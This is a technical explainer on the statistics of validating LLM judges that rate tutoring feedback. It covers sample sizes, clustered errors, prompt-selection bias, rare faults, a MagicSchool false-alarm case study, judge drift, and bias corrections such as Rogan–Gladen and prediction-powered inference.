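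When a sample is divided into parts, the parts can become too small for any estimate. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots offer help users have not asked for, validated its judge on a sample with only about four items for each combination of model and situation. The researchers state that this is too few to estimate kappa for individual models, and they limit their claim to overall pass rates.

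If people rate every message on every criterion, splitting the results by criterion doesn't reduce the sample size, but it does increase the chance that at least one result is misleading. With five criteria and three student groups, a report would contain 15 intervals. If these were independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one missed the true value would be 54%. A surprising result for one criterion in one group is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to collect more ratings there.

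### Messages about the same question

All the intervals so far assume that each message provides separate evidence, but messages about the same question often don't. If a judge misunderstands a question, it is likely to misjudge much of the feedback on it.

The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is 0 if the judge's agreement with people on one message says nothing about the next message on that question, and 1 if the judge is right about either all the messages on a question or none of them. With *m* messages per question, sampling error grows as if the sample were smaller by a factor called the design effect:

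design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

Chen and colleagues' 360 rated messages covered only 15 questions, or 24 messages per question. The paper doesn't report ρ, but even a value of 0.05 would give a design effect of 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15. The 360 messages would then carry as much information as about 167 unrelated ones. On identifying issues, o1 and the human raters agreed about 57% of the time, and the margin of error for that rate would be 7.5 points instead of 5. With the same ρ, 360 messages spread over 90 questions would be equivalent to about 313 unrelated ones.

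The value of ρ can vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for a different outcome, whether language models solve problems. It was typically about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, but 0.74 for mathematics problems made by changing the details of one template. If ρ were 0.74, the 360 messages would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. A course that gives every pupil the same subtraction problem with different numbers could be closer to the mathematics case.

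Qiu also drew many samples of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between samples. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. An interval that ignored the templates had almost the same width in both cases, and in the second case it contained the true score only about half the time.

A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating the messages on each question as a group. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A cluster bootstrap also accounts for grouping, by redrawing whole groups instead of single items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used this method for its validity judge's kappa, redrawing whole submissions.

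Such corrections work poorly with few groups. In the mathematics experiment, a cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from earlier data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. A developer who has already validated a judge on one set of questions could estimate ρ from that set and use it for the next.

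The correction matters when the developer wants to generalize from the sampled questions to others, such as next year's. If the developer only wants to describe a course with 15 questions, and the sample covers all of them, differences between questions add little or no sampling error, because the developer can't have drawn unusually easy ones by luck.

### Counting one message several times

Some studies report more comparisons than they have messages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy emotional attachment, and checked their LLM judge on 90 replies. Two people labelled each reply, and the researchers compared the judge's labels with each person's, which gave 180 comparisons. They report 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71.

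These 180 comparisons are not separate pieces of evidence, because the judge gave only one verdict per reply. The published percentages show how much they overlap. The two people disagreed on 10 replies, and the judge necessarily matched one of them each time. To reach 156 agreements in total, it must have matched both people on 73 of the other replies and neither on 7.

| Replies | Judge matched | Agreements |
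|---|---|---|
| 73 | both people | 146 |
| 10 | one of them | 10 |
| 7 | neither | 0 |

Scoring each reply as one observation of 1, 0.5 or 0 gives a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 if the 180 comparisons were independent. The 180 comparisons therefore give about as much precision as 118 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens only modestly, from 81–91% to 79–92%. The overlap between comparisons matters more when many people rate each message. With ten raters each, 30 messages would produce 300 comparisons but still only 30 verdicts from the judge.

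Agreement with individual annotators, who labelled 30 replies each, ranged from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.86. Chance could explain much of this difference between annotators, because the approximate intervals are 0.06 to 0.80 for the lowest kappa and 0.67 to 1 for the highest.

The first sample contained few replies for some of the nine behaviours in the rubric, so Huang and colleagues rated another 180 replies, 20 for each behaviour. Overall agreement was 82.2%, with a kappa of 0.65. Agreement was 97.5% on whether the chatbot had invented personal details, but only 70% on whether it had flattered the user. By the same calculation as before, the 40 comparisons on flattery are equivalent to about 23 independent ones, which gives an interval of 49% to 85%. This interval is narrow enough to show that the judge is worse on flattery than on invented details, but too wide to show whether the judge is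 usable for flattery.

### Choosing the best of several prompts

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when a developer picks the best of several judge prompts on the validation sample, part of the chosen prompt's score is luck. Suppose every prompt truly agrees with people on 80% of messages, and for any two prompts, one agrees with people and the other doesn't on 16% of messages. The table uses a normal approximation to estimate how many percentage points, on average, the best prompt's score would overstate its true agreement.

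| Prompts tried | 30 messages | 100 messages | 300 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

With ten prompts and 30 messages, the winning prompt would appear to agree with people on about 88% of messages instead of 80%. A confidence interval around 88% would not correct this, because it doesn't account for the nine prompts the developer discarded. The more errors the prompts share, the smaller the inflation. It is also smaller if one prompt is clearly better than the rest, since that prompt would usually win without luck.

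The same thing happens when a developer tries several cut-offs for turning a score into a pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises choosing the cut-off on one set of data and reporting the result on another, or using a method that accounts for the choice. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, tuned its judge prompt on 20 pairs of responses and held out 179 for testing. This kept the choice of prompt from biasing the result, but the annotators had seen an earlier judge's ratings, which could still have influenced their own.

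Separate data doesn't help if the developer chooses the judge by the wrong measure. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) split 515 tasks in half 1,000 times, each time choosing among 32 judge configurations on one half and testing the choice on the other. When the configuration was chosen for ranking pairs of outputs most accurately, its estimate of the share of outputs workers would accept was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing by the error in that estimate roughly halved the error and lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.018. A developer who wants to estimate how often feedback is good should therefore choose the prompt by its error on that estimate.

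### Telling two judges apart

Suppose judge A is right on 80% of messages and judge B on 75%. If both rate the same messages, only those on which exactly one judge is right affect the comparison. Suppose these make up 20% of all messages, with 12.5% where only A is right and 7.5% where only B is right.

Miller gives a formula for the number of messages needed to detect such a difference. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), it becomes

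*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²,

where *d* is the share of messages on which exactly one judge is right and *g* is the gap in accuracy. Here *n* = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025, or about 620. If the judges rated different messages, each would need about 1,090.

The smallest gap a developer could expect to detect is about 7 points with 300 messages and about 12 with 100. With 30 messages it is about 20 points, and judge A would have to be right in every case where only one of the two judges was right. Chen and colleagues compared three possible judges on 15 messages, which could have shown only a very large difference.

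For a pass/fail criterion, the developer can compare two judges with far fewer human ratings. When both judges give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so a human rating of that message can't change the difference in their accuracy. The developer can run both judges on 620 messages and have people rate only the 124 or so on which the judges disagree. This shows which judge is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is.

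Arawjo recommends using a method by Bonett and Price to calculate the interval around the difference in accuracy between A and B. The method adds one to the number of messages that only A gets right and one to the number that only B gets right. If those numbers are 13 and 7 out of 100 messages, A leads by 6 percentage points, and the interval runs from −3 to +15. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can't yet say that A is better.

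### Published advice on sample size

Recommended sample sizes for kappa range from about a dozen to nearly 800, mostly because studies are designed to show different things.

The smallest samples support only weak claims. *Cultural Adaptation of a Survey to Assess Medical Providers' Knowledge* needed 25 people to distinguish a kappa of 0.50 from zero. The same test of an LLM judge would show only that it agrees with people better than chance. *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register* cites estimates of 13 to 66 patients for distinguishing a kappa of 0.40 from 0.90, but few developers need a study to tell a mediocre judge from a nearly perfect one.

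Estimating kappa takes more messages. *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* calculated that 78 patients would be enough to estimate a kappa of 0.5 to within 0.2 on a three-point scale. *Femoral fracture classification in the Swedish Fracture Register* calculated that 116 fractures would be enough to estimate a kappa near 0.5 to within 0.1. A pass/fail criterion needs more messages than that, because fractures fall into many categories, so two doctors rarely agree by chance and the estimate of kappa is more precise. With two equally common labels, the short formula gives about 290 messages for the same interval.

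The largest sample size requirements come from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024), a guide for radiologists. In its examples with two equally common labels, distinguishing a kappa of 0.70 from 0.60 requires 503 patients, and estimating a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05 requires 784. Estimating an accuracy of 85% to within 5 points requires only 196. A sample large enough to estimate accuracy can therefore be much too small to estimate kappa.

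Monti and colleagues also calculate that comparing two tests with accuracies of 95% and 90% on the same patients takes 438 patients. This is close to what Miller's formula gives if the two tests' errors are unrelated. LLM judges often make the same errors, which reduces the number of messages needed. If exactly one judge was right on only 6% of messages, about 180 messages would be enough. A small pilot with both judges would show which assumption is more realistic.

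The sample sizes advised for LLM judges are smaller because they serve different purposes. Calderon and colleagues advise 50 to 100 messages for deciding whether a judge can replace a human rater. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That is a minimum for the calculation to work, and an agreement rate from 15 messages would still usually have an interval more than 30 points wide.

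### Sample sizes and the claims they support

The figures below apply to a random sample of unrelated messages, rated on one criterion, with a prompt chosen using other data. If several messages share a question, the developer should divide the number of messages by the design effect before choosing a row. The column on two judges applies when exactly one of them is right on 20% of messages.

| Rated messages | Interval if agreement is 90% | Margin on a kappa near 0.5 | Gap between two judges it can usually detect | A claim it can carry |
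|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | ±0.32 | 20 points | The judge isn't rating at random, and a type of error that never occurred in 30 chances has a rate below about 10% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | ±0.18 | 12 points | The judge agrees with people on at least four messages in five |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | ±0.10 | 7 points | Agreement is within about 4 points of the reported figure, with rough results for two or three large student groups |
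| 620 | 87% to 92% | ±0.07 | 5 points | A judge with 80% accuracy is better than one with 75% |

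## What if bad feedback is rare?

Those sample sizes count every rated message, but only the bad ones can show whether a judge catches bad feedback. If 1% of messages are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and then it can't be used to test whether the judge catches them. People would have to rate about 3,000 randomly chosen messages to find 30 bad ones, or about 30,000 if only one message in 1,000 were bad.

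When bad messages are rare, most of a judge's flags can also be wrong. Suppose one message in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags 95% of bad messages and passes 99% of good ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 messages.

| | Bad (100) | Good (99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags (1,094)** | 95 | 999 |
| **Judge passes (98,906)** | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct. Catching every bad message would barely change this figure, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 16%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, shows the same pattern. If 2% of citations were invented, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer invented citations, but its flags would be correct more than twice as often because it raised far fewer false alarms.

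Bad feedback isn't always this rare. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* found errors in 167 of 2,389 feedback messages on a mock statistics exam, or 7%. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a much lower rate from a trial in UK schools, where human tutors approved or changed each message that an AI maths tutor drafted. The tutors later found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, about 0.1%, but they looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. If 0.2% of the other 2,691 drafts contained an error, the total would roughly double.

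### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including chatbots, lesson planners and writing feedback tools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the company's quality checks. The company runs a separate LLM judge for each kind of failure, such as giving away too much of an answer. The judges flag messages but don't block them. Analysts read the flags and decide whether to change the product.

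Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. The team had a second model re-examine every flag, and it confirmed only 6% of them. Some of the others may still have been right, because the second model can miss faults too. Suppose it caught only 25% of real faults, which is still more than most judges caught in the study by Jain and colleagues, and never confirmed a false alarm. Then 24% of the flags would be right, and the other 76% would still be false alarms.

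A separate problem arose when a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the measurement had changed, not the product.

### Three remedies

MagicSchool first changed its system to run the same judge several times and flag a message only if the judge failed it every time. The judge ran up to five times and stopped at the first pass, so most good messages needed only one run. Messages with mixed verdicts went on a lower-priority list. The table uses invented figures to show how such a rule affects different messages.

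| Message | Flagged in one run | In all of three | In all of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant fault | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Borderline fault | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| Good message, occasionally misread | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Good message, almost always misread | 95% | 86% | 77% |

The rule removes occasional false alarms, but it leaves most of those the judge repeats and hides faults the judge catches only some of the time. For three of MagicSchool's judges, going from one run to three without changing the rubric cut flags by about 40% on average. Occasional errors would almost all have disappeared, so the judge must have raised many of the remaining flags consistently.

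Other studies also find that repeated runs share their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated runs of the same model. Using different models may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Repetition helped more in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which estimates that a single run gets about 14 of 100 comparisons between two answers wrong, and a majority vote of 11 runs about 5. Close comparisons leave more room for random error, which repetition can reduce.

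For lenient judges, a low threshold for rejecting comments is a better choice than a unanimous rule. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment if at least 4 of 14 models called it invalid. This caught 31% of invalid comments, compared with 19% for a majority vote, and still passed 95.5% of valid ones.

MagicSchool also chose a judge model for each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgements of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics. The team tested combinations of model and number of runs, because the best model often depended on the number of runs.

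The remaining change was to narrow the rubrics. Depending on the criterion, the team required a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the response, or stopped any single checklist item from causing a fail. Under the old rubric for flattery, for example, a response failed if it had three phrases of excessive praise close together. In practice, warm feedback that made specific corrections could also fail. The new rubric requires at least five such phrases, and the praise must visibly displace educational content.

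A response with four empty compliments could therefore fail the old rubric and pass the new one. Part of the drop in flags comes from this change in what counts as a fault, which doesn't make the judge better at finding faults. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three remedies separately, but their records suggest that the rubric changes mattered most.

### Who decided which flags were true?

The team compared the old and new judges on 2,482 artificial requests designed to be difficult, with responses written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

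| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were true | 24 | 43 |
| Share that were true | 0.6% | 49% |

MagicSchool's own team decided which flags were true, and it used different methods for the two columns. It judged some of the 4,002 earlier flags by fixed rules, such as dismissing a flag when the judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict, and people assessed the rest. People checked all 88 later flags by hand. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge the difference and report no agreement rate between reviewers. At least 19 of the 43 later true flags are new, so either the old judges missed those faults or the first audit wrongly dismissed them. The drop in volume is too large for the audit method to explain, but the change in precision is less certain.

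Of the 43 true flags, 30 concerned malformed or cut-off responses, which have little to do with teaching quality. On the other 19 criteria, 13 of 58 flags (22%) were true. This count follows the main text, which describes all 20 flags for incomplete answers as false alarms. A table caption describes them as true, but that would bring the total number of true flags to at least 50.

Precision could also be lower in ordinary use, because the team chose requests likely to cause failures. If true faults were ten times rarer and false alarms stayed as common, only about 9% of flags would be correct. Precision also doesn't measure how many faults the judges missed. The team didn't label the whole set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own responses on 12 of the 21 criteria, so self-preference could have led it to miss some faults.

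### A test with 570 severe failures

Rohlfs and colleagues built 570 synthetic cases, 12 to 79 per judge, to check that the new judges still caught serious failures. The old judges had caught 73.3% to 100% of their cases, and the new ones caught them all. Using the exact confidence interval, they give a lower bound on the catch rate of 73.5% for the judges with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79.

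Those bounds assume that the cases are a random sample of severe failures and were not used to choose the judge, but neither assumption held here. For critical criteria such as student safety, the team rejected any configuration that missed a case, so the chosen judge had to score 100%. For the other criteria, it rejected configurations whose detection rate fell sharply.

The cases were also deliberately obvious. In one, a student asks why mitochondria are called the powerhouse of the cell, and the reply says only that they make energy, "which is important". The team kept a case only if human reviewers and several LLM judges agreed that the fault was unambiguous, so the final judges were likely to agree too. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say that the result doesn't measure what share of all failures the judges catch.

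In the invented example above, requiring five failed runs reduces detection from 99% to 95% for a blatant fault, but from 60% to 8% for a borderline one. The loss on borderline faults matters because feedback can be partly right, but a test made up of blatant faults would show almost none of it. Rohlfs and colleagues write that "we do not validate against human labels here", and cite as stronger evidence a clinical study that compared its judge with clinicians' ratings. They also say that their unanimous rule would be unsuitable for screening messages before users see them.

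### Planting faults in ordinary messages

A developer can make a harder test by taking feedback that teachers passed and adding one fault to each message. The judge should rate both versions separately, because a judge that flags everything would catch every planted fault.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this method on records of AI agents working with patient data. She made 416 faulty copies of correct records, each with one error, and calculated

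paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. If an error didn't change that answer, they were no more likely to flag the faulty copy than the original. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, paired discrimination on these errors rose to about 0.8. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to any change. *EngTrace* (2025) applied a stricter test to individual cases. It planted 120 defects in engineering solutions and counted a defect as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and passed the original.

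For the subtraction feedback, a developer could take a correct comment that the pupil subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, and change it to say that the pupil forgot to reduce the tens. A judge that can't see the pupil's working can't tell which comment is right. If a judge flags 40 of 50 altered messages and 10 of their 50 originals, it has caught 80% of the planted faults but also flagged 20% of the originals, so its paired discrimination (Youden's J calculated on matched pairs) is only 0.60.

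The planted faults should copy mistakes that people have found in real feedback, including subtle ones, because a test with only obvious faults would make the judge look better than it is.

### When the judge model changes

These results apply only to the model the developer tested. When bad feedback is rare, a small change in a judge can matter. In the example with one bad message in 1,000, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would cut the share of flags that are correct from 9% to under 5%, although overall agreement would fall by only about one percentage point.

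A developer also can't assume that a newer model is stricter or more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set, but the difference on ordinary proposals was small enough to be due to chance. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of another model, MiniMax, and found no significant gain in accuracy in any of nine tests.

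Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 judge calls before switching judges. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the developer can adjust for the shift. If the order has changed, the developer has to rescore earlier messages with the new judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it.

A vendor may also change a model without notice. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items and regularly has the current judge rescore some of them. Because the items and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between judge and human scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs. When faults are rare, the fixed set needs known bad messages as well as good ones, because a random set of 100 might contain no bad ones.

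### Combining three samples

When bad messages are rare, a developer can't answer every question about a judge with a single sample. Suppose a course has 10,000 messages, 100 of them bad, and the judge flags 60 of the bad ones and 99 of the good ones. The developer knows only that the judge flagged 159 messages, and could have people rate the following.

| Part | Messages | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
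| Random sample of all messages | 300 | How common bad feedback is, and how often the judge flags good messages; it may also reveal unexpected faults |
| Extra random sample of flagged messages | 100 | What share of flags are right, and so roughly how many bad messages the judge caught |
| Planted faults, compared with their originals | 60 | Whether the judge can detect particular kinds of fault |

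Raters would find about 38 of the 100 flagged messages bad, which implies that the judge caught about 60 bad messages in all. The number it missed is much less certain. The random sample would contain one of the 40 missed messages on average, and about 30% of the time it would contain none. In that case, up to about 100 of the messages the judge passed, or about 1%, could be bad, and the judge could have caught anywhere from 38% to all of the bad messages. Planted faults can't settle this, because they may be easier or harder to detect than the real faults the judge missed.

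To narrow the range, people can rate more of the passed messages that are most likely to be bad, such as those that failed some runs but not all. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, which gives riskier posts a higher chance of selection and then reweights the results. A developer who samples by verdict must also reweight. Using the risk scores made the share of violations in Pinterest's sample 6 to 11 times higher. People also check a random part of each day's sample.

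Raters should see all three parts shuffled together, because people also miss rare faults. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average, and majority votes of seven did no better. In a later field experiment, people missed fewer cancerous cells when they were given practice images with known answers, half of them cancerous.

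Teachers reading feedback may behave differently, but mixing the three parts would raise the share of bad messages they see from 1% to about 22%. The planted faults also help check the raters. If a teacher passes a message with a planted fault, a colleague who knows about the edit can decide whether the teacher missed the fault or the message was still acceptable.

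## Can a small human sample correct the judge's scores?

A developer who finds that a judge is too lenient can still use its ratings. If people have rated 150 messages, and the judge has rated those and 10,000 more, the developer can use the 150 to estimate how far off the judge's pass rate is and then adjust it. The adjustment removes the bias, but the result is only a little more precise than the human ratings alone. For the completeness ratings in the study by Koutcheme and colleagues, 150 human ratings plus any number of GPT-4's ratings give an estimate about as precise as 210 human ratings alone.

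### Why good agreement can hide a biased average

Nearly all of GPT-4's errors on completeness were wrong passes, which is why it passed 75% of the messages and the expert only 55%. The agreement rate counts wrong passes and wrong fails together, so it only loosely limits the bias in the pass rate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge with 90% agreement can report a pass rate up to 10 points too high or too low. If the bias can differ between systems, 90% agreement guarantees the right ranking only for systems whose pass rates are more than 20 points apart. In one of their tests, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, but grading ten leading models against its key badly scrambled their ranking.

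They also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some more. Every extra correct answer then differs from the judge's answer, so the judge scores the best model lowest. Something similar could happen with feedback if a judge can't detect a subtle bug and fails the comments that name it.

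Having the judge rate more messages doesn't reduce the bias. With 10,000 ratings, GPT-4's pass rate on completeness would be precise, at 75% plus or minus 1 point, but still wrong. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged items, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value unless the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

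Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the first section's formula for the judge's expected pass rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate gives

judge's pass rate = true pass rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true pass rate gives

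true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The subtraction judge, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, passes 67.5% of messages when half of them are good. The correction recovers the true share of good messages: (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.275 ÷ 0.55 = 50%.

"True" here means what the human raters would say.

GPT-4's sensitivity was 79 of 82 (0.963) and its specificity was 34 of 68 (0.50). Suppose it then rates an unlimited number of messages from the same system and passes 75.3% of them, the same share as in the sample. The corrected rate is (0.753 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.963 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.253 ÷ 0.463, or 55%. If it passed 70% instead, the corrected rate would be 43%. Dividing by 0.463 more than doubles any difference in the judge's pass rate, including differences due to chance, so a drop of about 5 points in the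 pass rate becomes a drop of nearly 12 in the estimate.

### The interval and the number of labels

Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in the judge's pass rate and in the two error rates. Before some small-sample adjustments, its standard error is the square root of

[*j*(1 − *j*) ÷ *N* + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*) ÷ *b* + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*) ÷ *g*] ÷ (*se* + *sp* − 1)².

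Here *j* is the judge's pass rate on *N* messages, *t* is the corrected rate, and *se* and *sp* are the sensitivity and specificity. People failed *b* messages in the validation sample and passed *g*. For completeness:

- With unlimited judged messages, the first term is zero.
- The specificity term is 0.453² × 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 68 = 0.00076.
- The sensitivity term is 0.547² × 0.963 × 0.037 ÷ 82 = 0.00013.
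- Their sum divided by 0.463² is 0.0041, and its square root is 0.064.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points. The adjustments add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each error-rate calculation, which shifts the centre of the interval slightly. The final interval runs from 42% to 68%. The expert's 150 labels alone give 55% plus or minus 8 points, so in this case the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge.

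Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled messages are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, using a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and passes 30% of messages. This case is unusually easy. A judge with 70% specificity passes 30% of messages even when all of them are bad, so the corrected pass rate is 0% and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even here, the published formula gives a width of 13 points for 100 good and 100 bad messages, and getting below 10 takes nearly 200 of each. If the same judge passed 60% of messages, the corrected rate would be 50%, and a width below 10 points would take about 650 labels. People could reach the same width without a judge by rating about 385 messages.

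Some of this cost depends on the mix of labels. In the completeness example, the specificity term makes up 85% of the uncertainty, so labels on bad messages are the more valuable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of, for example, ten messages that people pass and ten that they fail. The developer uses it to estimate the judge's two error rates and then divides the remaining labels so that

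bad messages ÷ good messages ≈ (1 ÷ judge's pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)).

With error rates estimated from all 150 completeness labels, the rule gives a split of 77 bad messages and 73 good ones instead of 68 and 82. This reduces the margin only from 12.6 points to about 12. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, but GPT-4's specificity was far below 1. The best possible split, about 103 bad messages and 47 good ones, would give a margin of 11.4 points.

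The larger difficulty is that nobody knows which messages are bad until people have rated them. If 10% are bad, people would have to rate about 1,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 bad ones, and those ratings by themselves would give a good estimate of the pass rate. The rule is more useful to a developer who already has labelled messages from earlier checks.

### Prediction-powered inference

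The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human sample only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores the most direct evidence in the sample, which is the share of messages people passed. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that share and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample).

If the judge passes fewer messages in the large set than in the sample, the sample was probably a little better than average, and the estimate should come down. The judge's leniency cancels out, since it raises both pass rates equally.

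A poor judge can make this adjustment too large. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the difference in brackets by a weight calculated from the sample. With unlimited judged messages, the best weight is the covariance between the human and judge ratings divided by the variance of the judge's ratings. For pass/fail ratings, there is an easier way to get the same number. The expert passed 79 of the 113 messages that GPT-4 passed (69.9%) and 3 of the 37 that it failed (8.1%). The weight is the difference between these shares, 0.62. If GPT-4 passed 70% of the large set, the estimate would be

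0.547 + 0.62 × (0.700 − 0.753) = 51%.

A developer who samples equal numbers of passed and flagged messages must reweight the results by verdict. Reweighting here gives the same result: 70% × 69.9% + 30% × 8.1% = 51%.

The margin depends on the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 0.535 here. Its square is 0.286. That is the share of the variance in the expert's labels that GPT-4's ratings account for, so the judge can remove 28.6% of the sampling variance. The expert's labels have a variance of 0.547 × 0.453 = 0.248, and

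standard error = √(0.248 × (1 − 0.286) ÷ 150) = 0.034,

for a margin of 6.7 points. Without a judge, people would need 150 ÷ (1 − 0.286) = 210 labels to do as well.

Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is also a version of this formula, with a weight of 1 ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so all the methods can be compared by their weights. The margins below apply when GPT-4 passes 75% of the large set.

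| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate if GPT-4 passes 75% of the large set | Estimate if it passes 70% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 55% | 55% | ±8.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | 55% | 51% | ±6.7 |
| PPI | 1 | 55% | 49% | ±7.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.16 | 55% | 43% | ±12.6 |

All four margins are calculated as if the 150 messages were unrelated. The messages came from only 15 exercises, so the real margins for a wider range of exercises are probably larger.

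Even with unlimited ratings from GPT-4, the best method narrows the margin of error by little more than a point. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 75% of messages, and with a judge of that accuracy, the precision of the estimate still depends mostly on the human sample.

The order in the table holds beyond these data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass/fail ratings no comparable method is more precise than PPI++. In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

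They also tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 human choices, and the researchers used a random 10% as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a width of about 23 to 26 points, so even PPI++ seems to have gained nothing from the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Correction was still better than using the raw win rates, because for three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the intervals around the raw rates never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

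Untuned PPI can be worse than human labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the judge's ratings is more than twice their covariance with the human ratings, which corresponds to a best weight below one half. GPT-4's selectivity ratings are close to this boundary, with a best weight of 0.52, and untuned PPI narrows the margin only from 8.0 points to 7.9.

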